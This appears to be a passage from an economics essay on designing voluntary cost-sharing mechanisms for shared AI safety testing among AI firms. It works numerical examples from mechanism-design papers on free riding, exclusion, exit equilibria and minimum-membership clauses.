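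Under his formula, the organisers of a testing pool can pay less to keep firms honest when the firms' costs are correlated. Suppose the organisers have money to compensate firms for taking part, and each firm's cost is 0 or 1. Nobody knows what share of firms have high costs, and any share from none to all is equally likely. The cheapest way to compensate high-cost firms is to pay them only if every firm reports a high cost. With three firms, a high-cost firm thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that the other two have high costs too, so a payment of 2 covers its cost on average. A firm with no costs puts that chance at 1 in 6, so it expects only 0.33 from lying, and the organisers can keep it honest by paying it that amount. They would have to pay it 1 if costs were independent. With ten firms and correlated costs, they would have to pay it only 0.1.

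It would be hard to persuade firms to join the ten-firm version. Each high-cost firm would receive 5.5 if all ten reported high costs, and nothing otherwise, so it would go unpaid nine times in eleven. All ten could also agree to report high costs and collect 55 between them. Pesendorfer assumes that organisers can borrow or insure to cover such swings in payments. He found that even if they can't, large groups have some chance of going ahead, which is better than when costs are independent but not fully efficient.

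### When refusing doesn't mean getting nothing

A firm's willingness to join also depends on what happens if it refuses. The usual assumption is that one veto stops the project. Grüner, in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, instead assumes that if someone rejects the efficient mechanism, the group takes a majority vote, and if the vote passes, everyone pays an equal share. Participants who place a low value on the project may then accept the efficient mechanism because majority rule would make them pay more. Grüner and Koriyama (2012) later published this work in a journal under the same title. The result shows that an efficient, voluntary mechanism may exist, but not that one always does.

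The gain is modest for the three firms with values of 1 or 3. To buy the suite whenever at least one firm has a high value, they need its price to be at most 1.29 per firm if a veto means no suite, or at most 1.4 if a veto leads to a majority vote. At 1.4, a low-value firm expects to lose 0.1 under the vote, because there is a 1 in 4 chance that the other two outvote it and it pays 1.4 for something worth 1. It would therefore accept an efficient mechanism that also costs it 0.1 on average. At 1.5 per firm, the price in the table, the efficient mechanism would cost it about 0.19 on average and the vote only 0.125, so it would choose the vote.

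The bigger difficulty for AI firms is that a majority vote can't bind a firm that is free to leave before paying. Firms would have to commit to accepting the vote before they knew their own costs, perhaps as part of a commitment lasting several years like the Frontier Model Forum's. Otherwise, a government would have to enforce the vote.

Neeman (1999) also changed the default, by dividing the legal rights. Residents will understate the harm from pollution if the plant has the right to pollute, because they have to pay it to stop, and will overstate the harm if they have the right to clean air. Neeman gave the plant the right to produce up to some intermediate level and showed that the two temptations can offset each other. In one example with 15 residents, voluntary bargaining is fully efficient if that level is between 53.1% and 53.8% of the maximum, but with slightly different preferences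 no level works. Even then, efficiency can require only a small amount of compulsion, and in one class of examples that amount shrinks very quickly as the group grows.

The equivalent for AI firms might be a default amount of testing, which they could raise or lower by agreement. A firm that wanted less would have to compensate the others, so exaggerating its costs would no longer be free. But someone would have to impose the default, and the range in Neeman's example is less than one percentage point wide. A regulator would need to know a lot about the firms to find that range.

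Schmitz (2001), in *The Coase Theorem, Private Information, and the Benefits of Not Assigning Property*, gives a two-party example in which bargaining works better if neither party starts with any rights. A strong right gives its holder a reason to hold out, because the holder does well even without a deal. Every AI firm is currently in that position, because it can keep releasing models without joining any agreement.

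### When the bill grows more slowly than the group

Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies only when the cost rises with the size of the group. Some safety tests don't meet this condition, including the 2025 biology trial, whose cost was mostly fixed.

Xi and Xie worked out how much this changes in a model where values are independent and never negative, honesty must be a dominant strategy, and no member may ever end up worse off. The most organisers can collect grows roughly in line with √n, where n is the number of members, so a group 25 times as large can cover a cost about five times as large. If the cost grows more slowly than √n, as with the fixed cost in Hellwig's 2003 result, some mechanisms cover it on average once the group is large enough, and the chance that the project goes ahead approaches 100%. If the cost grows faster than √n, as it does in Mailath and Postlewaite, where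 it is proportional to membership, that chance goes to zero.

The example shows the same contrast. Subtracting the 1 that every firm is sure to gain leaves values of 0 or 2 and a remaining bill of 0.5 per firm. With six firms, the bill is 3 and the best chance of buying is 62.5%, as in the table. If the bill rises with each new member, the chance falls to 49% with ten firms and 1.6% with 100. If the bill stays at 3, the chance rises to 71% with ten firms and about 93% with 100, because each new firm brings in a little more money without adding to the cost.

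Xi and Xie's mechanisms also require less information, because the organisers need to know the firms' average values but not the odds of every possible value. The organisers approve the project if the reported total comes close enough to its expected level, and charge each firm the lowest value it could have reported and still had the project approved. The lower information requirement would suit a new arrangement, but the guarantee applies only to large groups, and six firms are probably too few to rely on it.

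The shared bill should therefore cover only fixed costs. Designing the tasks, recruiting volunteers and publishing the methods cost about the same for three firms or ten. Placing evaluators inside each company costs more with every member, so each firm could pay for its own evaluators. That expense would then reduce the firm's net value without adding to the shared bill.

### AI firms with common risks and similar costs

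AI firms face common risks, such as a new jailbreak that works on several models. Organisers can use Crémer and McLean's bets to exploit a common risk only while firms have separate private evidence about it. Once the jailbreak is public, every firm values shared testing more, but no firm learns anything from it that its rivals don't know.

*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) proves that voluntary bargaining fails in large groups if the rules treat all members alike, even when each member's information is closely related to that of its neighbours. The theorem doesn't cover a hidden factor that affects everyone at once, but it does apply if everyone knows that factor and only the remaining differences are private.

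Once the organisers have taken public news into account, AI firms still differ in things like how many engineers they can spare and whether a review would delay their next model. These differences probably have little to do with a rival's staffing or release schedule, so it is reasonable to treat the firms' values as approximately independent. Bets would also require the organisers to know how the firms' private information is related, and there are too few firms and too few years of data to estimate that.

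Similar costs help in a different way. Suppose the firms' net values are 1.4 or 1.8 instead of 1 or 3, and the suite still costs 1.5 per firm. The chances of buying it are the same as in the table, because the cost is at the same point in the range. But the range is a fifth as wide, so the gains and losses are a fifth as large, and the average loss to ten firms from having to agree falls from 1.39 to 0.28. If the firms' lowest possible value is also above 1.5, they can split the bill equally and the problem disappears.

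How much the organisers know about the lowest possible net value therefore matters more than how clever their payment rule is. Suppose the organisers of the $8 million suite for A, B and C know only that each firm's net value is between $1 million and $5 million, with every value equally likely. Buying the suite would be efficient 68% of the time. If all three firms have to agree, the organisers must turn it down unless the reported values total at least about $10.3 million, so they buy it 26% of the time. If they could rule out any net value below $2.67 million, each firm would be willing to pay a third of the bill, and the organisers could buy the suite every time.

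## When a firm that stays out still benefits

Most of the estimates so far assumed that a single refusal leaves every firm with nothing. Voluntary membership is harder to achieve if the other firms go ahead and publish what they find.

With the $8 million suite for A, B and C, A gets nothing by staying out and C gets $2 million, as before. B's case is close. A and C have net values of exactly $8 million between them, so without B they would just break even. Suppose they would go ahead, and that B, like C, gets half of its gain from the published results. In millions of dollars:

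| Firm | Net value as a member | What it gets by staying out | Most it would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | | 7.5 |

The organisers can't collect 8 however they divide the bill. If A and C would instead drop the suite unless B joined, B would get nothing by staying out, so it would pay up to 4. The organisers could then charge A 4, B 3 and C 1.

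The outcome in this example depends on what B expects the other two firms to do without it. No firm is hiding anything, and the organisers could know every figure in the table and still fail, so truthful reports wouldn't help them.

### Saijo and Yamato's joining game

Economists had mostly designed public-goods mechanisms for people who must take part. Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, made participation voluntary, using a two-stage game from their 1999 paper. First, all the firms decide at the same time whether to join. The members then see who has joined and use a mechanism to decide how much of the public good to buy and who pays. A firm that stays out keeps its money and still benefits from whatever the members buy. Every firm knows the others' preferences.

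The main results concern Lindahl mechanisms, in which each member pays a personal price per unit equal to what the last unit is worth to that member, and the prices add up to the cost of a unit. The members therefore buy the amount that is best for them as a group.

Take two firms, L and M, with numbers from one of Saijo and Yamato's examples. L has 3 to spend and M has 4, and a unit of testing costs 1. If x is the money a firm has left and y is the total testing, L's utility is x + 2 ln y and M's is x + 3 ln y. The logarithm makes each extra unit of testing worth less than the one before.

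If L and M both join, they buy 5 units of testing. L pays 2, has 1 left and gets a utility of 1 + 2 ln 5 = 4.219. If L stays out, M buys 3 units on its own, and L gets 3 + 2 ln 3 = 5.197. By staying out, L loses two units of testing, which are worth about 1.02 to it, and saves 2. M also does better by staying out if L joins, getting 6.079 instead of 5.828.

Joining is still far better for L than having no tests, and better than doing all the testing itself, which would give L 2.386. An organiser who compared membership only with these alternatives would wrongly expect L to join.

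The temptation grows with the group. Suppose n firms all have the utility x + β ln y. If they all join, each pays β and together they buy nβ units. If one leaves, the others buy (n − 1)β. The leaver saves β and loses

β ln(nβ) − β ln((n − 1)β) = β ln(n/(n − 1)).

A firm that leaves the group loses a benefit of 0.69β if the group had two firms, 0.41β if it had three and 0.18β if it had six. The loss is always less than the β the firm saves, so a firm gains by leaving. The same holds for any smaller group of two or more, so the only stable outcome is a single firm buying β units. Six firms together would do best to buy six times as much.

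Dividing the bill differently wouldn't keep all six firms in. Each would pay at most 0.18β to stay, or 1.09β in total, but the efficient amount of testing costs 6β.

### How general the result is

Saijo and Yamato proved that, with preferences of this form, the firm with the smallest β always gains by leaving a Lindahl mechanism. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of β values, provided each firm has enough money to pay its share. A firm wants to stay only if its β is at least 1.72 times the sum of the others', so at most one firm can want to stay.

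They also studied Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which a member spends a fixed share of its budget on the public good. Full membership is then possible, but only if that share is large. Two identical firms both join only if each would spend at least half its budget on testing. The minimum rises to 80% with three firms and 97% with ten. No AI firm spends close to these shares of its budget on safety tests.

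Another of their theorems applies to any mechanism, efficient or not, in which a new member never causes the existing members to pay more in total. Suppose a firm wouldn't buy another unit on its own, given what the others already buy. If it joins and pays for 2 units, the total rises by at most 2 units, which are worth less to the firm than it paid, so it loses by joining.

A large firm can get around this by paying more when a small one joins. Suppose L's β is still 2 but M's is 6. M would buy 6 units alone, and the efficient amount for both is 8. If M pays 7.5 and L pays 0.5, M spends 1.5 more than it would alone and gets two more units, which are worth 1.73 to it. L pays 0.5 for the same two units, which are worth 0.58 to it, so both firms are willing to make the deal. When the firms are closer in size, such a deal may not exist. Saijo and Yamato proved that no mechanism can get both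 to join if the larger β is less than 1.65 times the smaller, as with 2 and 3. They assumed only that the mechanism has an equilibrium in which payments cover the cost, and that a lone member does what is best for itself.

Firms that can't agree on who should stay out may do even worse. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, studied identical participants who each join with the same probability. In one case, a member of an efficient mechanism spends 30% of its budget on the public good. Each participant then has a 95% chance of joining in a group of two, 67% in a group of three and 19% in a group of ten. All three groups average about two members, and the group of ten has a 12% chance that nobody joins.

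A less ambitious arrangement can attract more members. If each member decides how much to give, the chance of joining in the group of ten rises to 24%, because members provide less of the public good and outsiders gain less by staying out. Participants are still 7% worse off on average than under the efficient mechanism. Wakayama and Yamato found the less ambitious arrangement better only when the group was large enough and placed a very high value on the public good.

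These results assume that any firm can buy tests on its own. Saijo and Yamato point out that if only the organisers could provide the good, and they cancelled it unless everyone joined, the ordinary participation test would be enough. AI firms already run their own tests, so nobody can withhold testing in this way. Saijo and Yamato also mention laboratory experiments in which cooperation emerged because some people acted out of spite, which their theory doesn't predict.

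### Projects that need every member

Free riding does less damage when a project has no smaller version. Suppose a test costs $12 million and each of three firms values it at $5 million. Two firms would not pay for it on their own, because it is worth only $10 million to them together. If all three join and split the cost equally, each pays $4 million and gains $1 million. If one leaves, the test doesn't happen and that firm gains nothing, so all three join.

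Now suppose each firm values the test at $7 million. If all three join, each pays $4 million and gains $3 million. If one leaves, it gains $7 million, because the other two together value the test at $14 million and will still buy it for $12 million. Neither of those two then has reason to leave, since the last firm would not pay $12 million for a test it values at $7 million. They each pay $6 million and gain $1 million, while the third firm pays nothing. This is unfair but still efficient, because the three firms gain $9 million in total, the same as if they had all joined.

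*A Voluntary Participation Game through a Unit-by-Unit Cost Share Mechanism* (Nishimura and Shinohara, 2007) gives the general condition. Membership is stable when the members together value the project at no less than its cost, but the rest would value it at less than its cost if any one of them left. This condition doesn't apply to testing that can be bought in any amount, because when one firm leaves, the others just buy a little less.

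Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed all-or-nothing projects of this kind in 1984. In their model each person either makes a fixed contribution or doesn't, and the project goes ahead if enough people contribute. They considered one version in which contributors get their money back if the project fails and another in which they don't. As in the 7-each example, there are equilibria in which exactly enough people contribute.

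The difficulty is deciding who they will be. Suppose the three firms that value the test at 7 can't coordinate, and each joins with probability p. A firm that joins gains 1 if exactly one other joins and 3 if both do. A firm that stays out gains 7 if both others join and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good when

2p(1 − p) + 3p² = 7p²,

which gives p = 1/3. At least two firms then join only 26% of the time, and the expected total gain falls from 9 to 2.33.

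Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson used a similar model in 2000 to challenge the idea, associated with Ronald Coase, that people who are free to bargain will reach an efficient agreement. Nishimura and Shinohara quote their complaint that mechanism designers skip "the vital first stage of voluntary participation". In Dixit and Olson's game, people decide whether to come to the meeting, and those who come then bargain over the project. Saijo and Yamato report that Dixit and Olson found that even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome.

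Membership can be very sensitive to the cost of attending the talks. In the 7-each example, if sending lawyers costs each firm more than about $170,000, the only outcome in which all three firms behave alike is that none of them attends. Three firms whose staff talk regularly could avoid this by choosing in advance which two will pay, and perhaps by taking turns as the free rider. Each would need to trust the others to pay when their turn came.

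### Joining one part at a time

Organisers can sometimes keep the advantage of an all-or-nothing project by dividing a larger project into parts. Suppose a test suite has two modules that cost 12 each. The biological module is worth 7 to each of three firms, and the cyber module is worth 5 to each. Buying both is efficient and would leave the firms 12 better off in total.

If each firm must join the whole suite or none of it, one of the three will leave. As a member, it would pay 8 for both modules and have a net gain of 4. If it leaves, the other two still buy the biological module but not the cyber one, and it gains 7 without paying. The other two gain 1 each, so the three firms gain 9 in total.

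Nishimura and Shinohara proposed asking firms to join separately for each unit. Two firms pay for the biological module and the third rides free. All three then have to pay for the cyber module, because any two together value it at only 10. The payers end up with 2 each and the free rider with 8, for a total of 12. Nishimura and Shinohara proved that an efficient equilibrium of this kind always exists in their model, though inefficient ones may also exist. They compare their procedure to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging substances, which countries tightened through later amendments.

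The order of the decisions matters because each firm benefits from more than one level of testing. Shinohara (2012), in *Participation and Demand Levels for a Joint Project*, studied people who each need a certain amount of a public good and gain nothing from less and nothing extra from more. In one example, three cities lie at different distances from a metropolis, and each wants a road long enough to reach it. An efficient equilibrium then exists even if people join only once, but it may not exist if each person benefits at several levels.

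A testing pool could therefore invite firms to sign up for modules individually, rather than for a broad programme whose size the members decide later. This works only if the organisers can't easily buy a cheaper version of a module when one firm drops out.

### The exit equilibrium

A firm that leaves may change its own behaviour too. In computer security, for example, it may keep protecting itself, which also helps the members. In what Naghizadeh and Liu call the *exit equilibrium*, the remaining members do what is best for them as a group, the leaver does what is best for itself, and each side correctly predicts what the other will do. A firm joins only if membership, after any payments, is at least as good for it as this outcome.

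Naghizadeh and Liu proved that no system of payments can guarantee efficiency, voluntary membership and a weakly balanced budget in every case where a firm that stays out still benefits. One of their counterexamples is a star-shaped network, in which security at the centre protects everyone but an outer firm's security protects only that firm and the centre.

Suppose a central firm maintains software that five others build on. Without protection, each of the six expects to lose $100 million. Each unit of protection costs $10 million and cuts the remaining expected loss of every firm it covers by 63%.

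1. The efficient plan is for the centre to buy all the protection, since each unit it buys covers six firms. It spends $40.9 million, which cuts each firm's expected loss to $1.67 million.
2. If the centre leaves, it considers only its own loss and spends $23 million. Each firm then expects to lose $10 million. The outer firms buy nothing, because more protection would cost any one of them more than it saved.
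3. As a member, the centre therefore spends $17.9 million more and loses only $8.3 million less. It won't join unless the others pay it at least $9.6 million.
4. If an outer firm leaves, the centre and the other four carry on with slightly less protection. The leaver's expected loss rises from $1.67 million to $2 million, so it would pay at most $0.33 million to stay.
5. The five outer firms together would pay at most $1.7 million, about $7.9 million less than the centre needs.

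The agreement would leave the six firms $32 million better off than if the centre had acted alone, but it needs outside money. In general, if protection costs c per unit and there are N firms, the payments they would accept total at most c(1 − ln N). This is negative for three or more firms.

The other counterexample is a network in which everyone's risk depends mainly on the least protected firm. A large group again cannot meet all the aims, but a small one can, because a firm that leaves and cuts its own protection also endangers itself. The group can be larger when risk depends more strongly on the least protected firm. If a catastrophe at one AI lab would destroy what all of them stand to win, as Gan assumes, a few leading labs might be able to meet all the aims.

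Firms can also meet all the aims when each depends more on the others' efforts than on its own, as long as they expect the right exit equilibrium. Suppose three firms each face a loss of $100 million. A unit of protection costs $1 million and cuts the other firms' remaining losses by 63% and the buyer's own by 39%. If all three cooperate, each bears a total cost of $2.6 million, including its remaining risk.

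If one firm leaves, two outcomes are possible. The other two firms may stop spending and rely on the leaver, which then has to protect itself at a total cost of $9.8 million. A firm that expects this will stay, and no payments are needed. But the other two may also keep spending, in which case the leaver spends nothing and bears a risk of only $0.1 million. Each outcome is an equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing its own spending. Naghizadeh and Liu expect that firms that deal with each other repeatedly could discourage departures by choosing the outcome that is worse for the leaver.

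### Private costs and free riding together

Climate treaties face the same two problems as shared safety testing among AI firms. A country can join and exaggerate its cost of cutting emissions, or it can stay out and benefit from the cuts that others make. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2001) gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States signed but refused to ratify in 2001.

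*A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2013) combines the two problems in one model. Each country chooses how much effort to make, and everyone can see the effort. Some of the benefit stays in the country and the rest goes to the whole world. A country with efficiency θ bears a cost of e²/(2θ) for effort e. The treaty can't tailor its terms to θ, either because only the country knows it or because the treaty must treat all countries alike. If any country refuses, all of them return to business as usual.

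In the best feasible contract, effort generally lies between business as usual and the efficient level. The least efficient countries carry on as before and pay into a common fund, which pays more efficient countries to do more. The least efficient pay exactly as much as they gain from this extra effort, so they are indifferent about joining. The treaty can't charge them more, which limits how much effort it can pay for.

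In simulations, a menu with two options achieved most of the gain from the best contract. A country can make a fixed payment and do as it likes, or make a different payment and receive a subsidy for each unit of effort.

The same menu could fund testing. Suppose a large number of firms have efficiencies spread evenly between 1 and 3. Each unit of testing is worth 0.5 to the firm that does it, and if every firm did one more unit, each would gain another 0.5 from the rest. With no agreement, a firm does 0.5θ units, although the efficient amount is θ. The organisers offer this choice:

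- Pay 0.378 and do as much testing as you like.
- Pay 0.714 and receive 0.4 for each unit of testing.

The tenth of firms with an efficiency below 1.2 choose to make the fixed payment and do no extra testing. The rest take the subsidy and do 0.9θ of testing. The payments exactly cover the subsidies, and the firms get 91% of the gain that full efficiency would bring. The organisers don't need to ask firms about their costs, because each firm's choice between the options reveals enough. But they must measure how much testing each firm does, which is harder than measuring a country's emissions.

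This success depends on what happens if a firm refuses to join. If the others carried on without it, the firm would pay nothing and still enjoy all the extra testing, which is worth 0.378 to it. Martimort and Sand-Zantman proved that when refusing brings no punishment, no contract does better than business as usual. In a very large group, one departure has almost no effect on the total, so every member would have to be fully compensated for its extra effort, and nobody would be willing to fund that compensation. If members could impose the worst possible outcome on any firm that refused, they would achieve full efficiency, but Martimort and Sand-Zantman think such threats unrealistic.

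With six AI firms, the others would notice if one left and might test less as a result, so free riding is a slightly smaller problem than in a large group. The organisers still have to give firms a believable reason to expect that refusing will leave them worse off.

### When the leading firm has the most to lose

A firm's outside option can also depend on its type. A leading AI firm may have good tests of its own and little need for anyone else's. It may also lose more by joining, because rivals could learn from its results what its next model can do.

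Suppose a leader and a follower each gain 6 from a shared suite. Taking part costs the leader 3, mostly through disclosure, and costs the follower 1. Without an agreement, the leader can gain 2 from its own tests and the follower gets nothing. The leader will therefore pay at most 1 to join, and the follower will pay up to 5. Together they will pay up to 6, so the organisers can cover a suite that costs 4 as long as they know which firm is which.

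If organisers don't know which firm is ahead, the follower can claim to be in the leader's position. Organisers who always buy the suite can then charge each firm no more than 1, so they raise only half the cost. Public benchmarks usually show who is ahead, but not how much the leader would lose by disclosing its results. A firm near the front can exaggerate that loss without much risk of contradiction.

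A related theorem concerns two parties who know that any agreement between them is worth having, but don't know how good each other's outside options are. Van Damme and Lang (2024) proved in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* that if they always reach an efficient agreement, the payoff each can expect from it cannot depend on its own outside option. The proof requires that the parties can transfer gains at a constant rate and that every combination of outside options is possible.

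Suppose two firms can share a gain of 10 by testing each other's models, and each has an outside option worth either 2 or 4. If claiming 4 earned a larger share, a firm with an outside option of 2 would claim 4 too, at no risk, because the agreement always goes ahead. Each firm's expected share must therefore be the same whatever it claims, and it must be at least 4 so that a firm with the better outside option will join. To reward firms with better outside options, the organisers would have to let some worthwhile agreements fail, so that a firm that exaggerated would risk losing the agreement.

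### What a refusal tells the other firms

Refusing to join can also change a firm's outside option by revealing something about its type. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey 1990, published in a journal in 1995) treats joining as a vote, and the agreement takes effect only if every firm votes yes. If a firm votes no, they all go back to competing, but the others now infer which types of firm would have wanted to refuse. Their inference is credible if exactly those types would gain by refusing once the others believed it.

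One of their examples is a cartel in which each firm knows only its own production costs. Suppose two firms sell in a market where the price is 30 minus their combined output, and each firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be 3 or 9. The table shows what each kind of firm could expect to earn.

| | Cost of 3 | Cost of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joining the agreement | 95 | 60 |
| Refusing, if the rival learns nothing from it | 90.25 | 42.25 |
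| Refusing, if the rival concludes that the firm's cost is 3 | 100 | 49 |

The low-cost firm, with a cost of 3, refuses to join, although by the usual test both kinds of firm would. Refusing is worth 100 to it because the rival cuts its output when it believes the firm has a low cost, as in the earlier example of competing firms. A firm with a cost of 9 would still rather join, so the rival is right to take a refusal as a sign of low cost.

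A refusal can also hurt the firm that makes it. In another of Cramton and Palfrey's examples, a buyer and a seller who can't agree on a price may go to a costly arbitrator. A seller who rejects the proposed deal appears to value the object highly, so the buyer expects to gain less from arbitration and is less willing to pay for it. This makes the proposed deal easier to accept.

Refusing shared tests can help or hurt an AI firm's reputation, depending on who is judging it. Rivals and investors may think the firm is too far ahead to need the tests, which would make refusing more attractive. Customers and regulators may suspect that it is hiding a fault. Organisers who expect suspicion can press firms to join by publishing a list of those they invited, but they should keep the invitations private if they expect refusal to be admired.

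## Making benefits depend on membership

B and C could each stay out of the $8 million suite and still get half of its benefit, because the organisers published the results. Organisers who want them to join can give outsiders less by keeping some benefits for members, cancelling the project unless enough firms join, or letting each firm see only as much as it contributes.

### How much to hold back

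Some benefits are easy to keep from outsiders. The organisers already have to keep the test questions private, because a developer could train its model to pass them. They can also send the detailed results only to members and give members a certificate, which is useful if customers or regulators recognise it. But if the tests lead developer A to fix a fault in its model, developer B is safer whether or not it has joined.

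The organisers can cover the bill by withholding only part of the benefit from outsiders. Let s be the share of its gain that B or C would still get as an outsider. In millions of dollars, B gains 5 from the tests and has a net value of 4, so it will pay at most 4 − 5s to join. C will pay at most 3 − 4s. A will pay up to 5, because there is no suite without it. Together they will pay up to 12 − 9s, which covers the bill of 8 as long as s is no more than 4/9. The organisers were 0.5 short when half the benefit was public, and withholding about 56% of it instead of 50% would close that gap.

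### Why leaving firms out makes honesty cheaper

Exclusion can also reduce information rents. In the earlier example, each firm's net value is 1 or 3, with equal odds, and the suite costs 1.5 per firm. In a group of 100, a high-value firm that claims a low value pays 1 and still gets the suite, so the organisers can't charge anyone much more than 1. If they exclude every firm that reports a low value, a high-value firm gains nothing by lying, so they can charge it 3. About half the firms pay, and the organisers collect an average of 1.5 per firm instead of 1.

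The drawback is that each low-value firm they exclude loses a benefit of 1, even though giving it the results would cost nothing. Samuelson raised the same objection about television, asking why anyone would stop a family from watching a programme when an extra viewer costs nothing.

For the 100 firms, exclusion is still worthwhile. Under the best rule, the chance of buying the suite rises from 1.6% to about 50%, and the firms get 24% of the possible gain instead of 2%. The organisers can let in about a quarter of the low-value firms. With ten firms or fewer, exclusion doesn't reduce rents enough to help in this example. Organisers of a small group can save the same rent, without losing any more value, by turning down the least valuable purchases.

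Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, showed that a large group's chance of going ahead depends on the most that any single fee could raise per firm, which is the fee multiplied by the share of firms that would pay it. As the group grows, the chance approaches 100% if this amount is more than the cost per firm, and zero if it is less. In the example, the best fee is 3 and half the firms would pay it, which raises 1.5 per firm, exactly the cost, so the chance is close to even.

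Norman proved that the organisers of a large group can do almost as well as possible by announcing a fixed fee, going ahead if enough firms pay it, and admitting only the firms that pay. Honesty is then a dominant strategy. If firms' values for the suite are spread evenly between 1 and 3 and the suite costs 1.1 per firm, a fee of about 1.28 covers the cost and 86% of firms pay it. A company running the suite for profit would charge 1.50 and exclude 25% of firms instead of 14%.

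A large group doesn't need to exclude anyone if the project's total cost is fixed, as in Hellwig's 2003 result. Norman explains that each member then has to contribute so little that even a small risk of losing the project is enough to make that member report truthfully.

### Serial cost sharing

To set the right fixed fee, the organisers have to know how likely firms are to value the results at different amounts. Hervé Moulin's serial cost sharing, published in 1994, doesn't require that knowledge and works for a group of any size. For a project that either goes ahead or doesn't, the organisers find the largest group of firms that would each pay an equal share of the cost. Those firms pay and get the results, and the organisers exclude the rest.

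An equal share of the $8 million suite is $2.67 million, which is less than the suite's net value to A, B or C, so all three join. If C reports a value of $2 million instead of $3 million, the organisers exclude C and charge A and B $4 million each. C saves $2.67 million but loses results worth $3 million to it. If A reports $2 million, B and C can't fund the suite alone, and A loses its gain of $2.33 million. The price a firm faces depends only on how many others are willing to pay, so it can't get the results for less by lying.

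However, the rule can waste a lot. If C's net value really were 2, the organisers would exclude it, and A and B would gain a total of only 1. Letting C in free would add another 2. If B's net value were also slightly lower, at 3.9, B would refuse to pay 4, and the organisers would cancel a suite worth 10.9 to the three firms.

Once A and B have paid, the organisers will be tempted to sell C the results for 2. All three firms could be better off that year. But any firm that expected a similar discount the next year would have a reason to report a low value.

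Serial cost sharing also works when firms want different amounts of testing. Suppose three firms want 2, 5 and 8 tests, and each test costs $1 million. All three firms split the cost of the first two tests. The two firms that want more split the cost of the next three, and the firm that wants eight pays for the last three alone. The firms pay $0.67 million, $2.17 million and $5.17 million, and each sees only the results of tests it helped to fund. A firm that wants few tests therefore doesn't pay for the extra tests its rivals want.

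Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, studied an auction-like mechanism with similar advantages. It makes honesty a dominant strategy, balances the budget exactly and leaves everyone willing to join. When the cost is fixed, it comes close to full efficiency in very large groups. But Dearden also proved that even with exclusion, no voluntary mechanism that balances its budget can be fully efficient. Full efficiency would require letting in everyone who values the results at more than the cost of serving one extra user, and a price low enough to do that wouldn't raise enough to pay for the tests.

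### The danger to the public

Withholding a finding from a firm can endanger people who use its models. Suppose the tests reveal an attack that also works on an outsider's model. If there is a 1% chance that the attack would do $1 billion of harm unless the outsider fixed the flaw, keeping the finding secret exposes the public to $10 million of expected harm. That is more than the whole suite costs, and members have little reason to consider most of that harm. A small developer that can't afford the fee may also need the results most.

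The organisers could send urgent warnings to everyone and keep the test questions, detailed measurements and certificate for members. For A, B and C, they can do this and cover the bill without outside money if and only if the warnings and any other public benefits make up no more than 4/9 of B's and C's gains. Delaying the release of less urgent findings to outsiders might also help, because AI firms release new models so often that seeing results six months early could be worth paying for.

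### Refusing to start without everyone

A minimum-membership clause cancels the project unless a stated number of firms join. Suppose the clause requires all three firms to join for the test that costs $12 million and is worth $7 million to each of them. If the other two join, a firm gains $3 million by joining and nothing by refusing. If all three believe the clause will be enforced, their total gain is $9 million, compared with an expected $2.33 million when they couldn't coordinate.

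The firms have good reason to doubt that the clause will be enforced. If one firm refuses, the other two still gain 1 each by paying for the test themselves, so they will ignore the clause, and the firm that refused will get 7 instead of 3. Writing the clause into a contract doesn't solve this, because the two remaining firms can agree to cancel the contract.

The first two firms need a commitment device that makes going ahead without the third costly or impossible. For example, each could deposit $2 million, which would go to a charity if they bought the test without the third. They would then lose $1 million each by going ahead. But they could offer the charity $500,000 to release them, and the charity would be better off accepting, so the terms of the deposit would have to forbid that. The first two firms also have to make their deposits before the third decides, and each would rather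 be the third.

A safer approach is to choose a project that isn't worth doing unless every firm joins, such as a comparison of all three firms' models. If the comparison is worth only 5.5 to each of two firms when the third firm's model is missing, they have no reason to pay for it, so no one has to rely on their promise not to.

If the firms buy a test every year, the two might also refuse to go ahead without the third, to build a reputation. Nobody would run the test while they waited, so each would forgo a gain of 1 this year, but once the third firm gave in, each would gain 3 a year instead of 1. The third firm has an even stronger reason to hold out, because it gets 7 a year instead of 3 if the others give in first.

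Requiring all three firms to join also gives each one a veto. If each firm independently has a 10% chance of having a private reason not to join, all three will be willing only 73% of the time, while at least two will be willing 97% of the time. Requiring only two members would make the test more likely to happen, but it would let the third firm free-ride.

### What people did in the laboratory

In experiments, people have been surprisingly willing to turn down a deal that lets others free-ride. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had groups of four play a game for 20 rounds. In each round, players said whether they would join an organisation that punished any member who didn't contribute everything they had to a public good. The willing players learned how many they were and voted, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed. Everyone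 then decided how much to contribute. The organisation couldn't punish outsiders, who still benefited from the members' contributions.

Players who cared only about money should form an organisation just large enough to pay off for its members, while the others stay out. By the final rounds, between 70% and 100% of groups had an organisation, but on average about 75% of the organisations included all four players. Players often rejected smaller organisations that would have left every member better off than having none. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. This dislike makes an all-or-nothing threat believable, because a player who stays out can expect the others to abandon the organisation.

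The result didn't carry over to larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, ran a similar game with groups of 4, 8 and 12, and the groups of 8 and 12 almost never formed an organisation. Each player started with 10 points, and the group got back 2.4 points for every point contributed, divided equally. In a group of four, each player ended with 23 points if all of them joined, after a 1-point membership cost. If one stayed out and contributed nothing, the three members got 17 each and the outsider got 28. If there was no organisation and nobody contributed, everyone kept 10.

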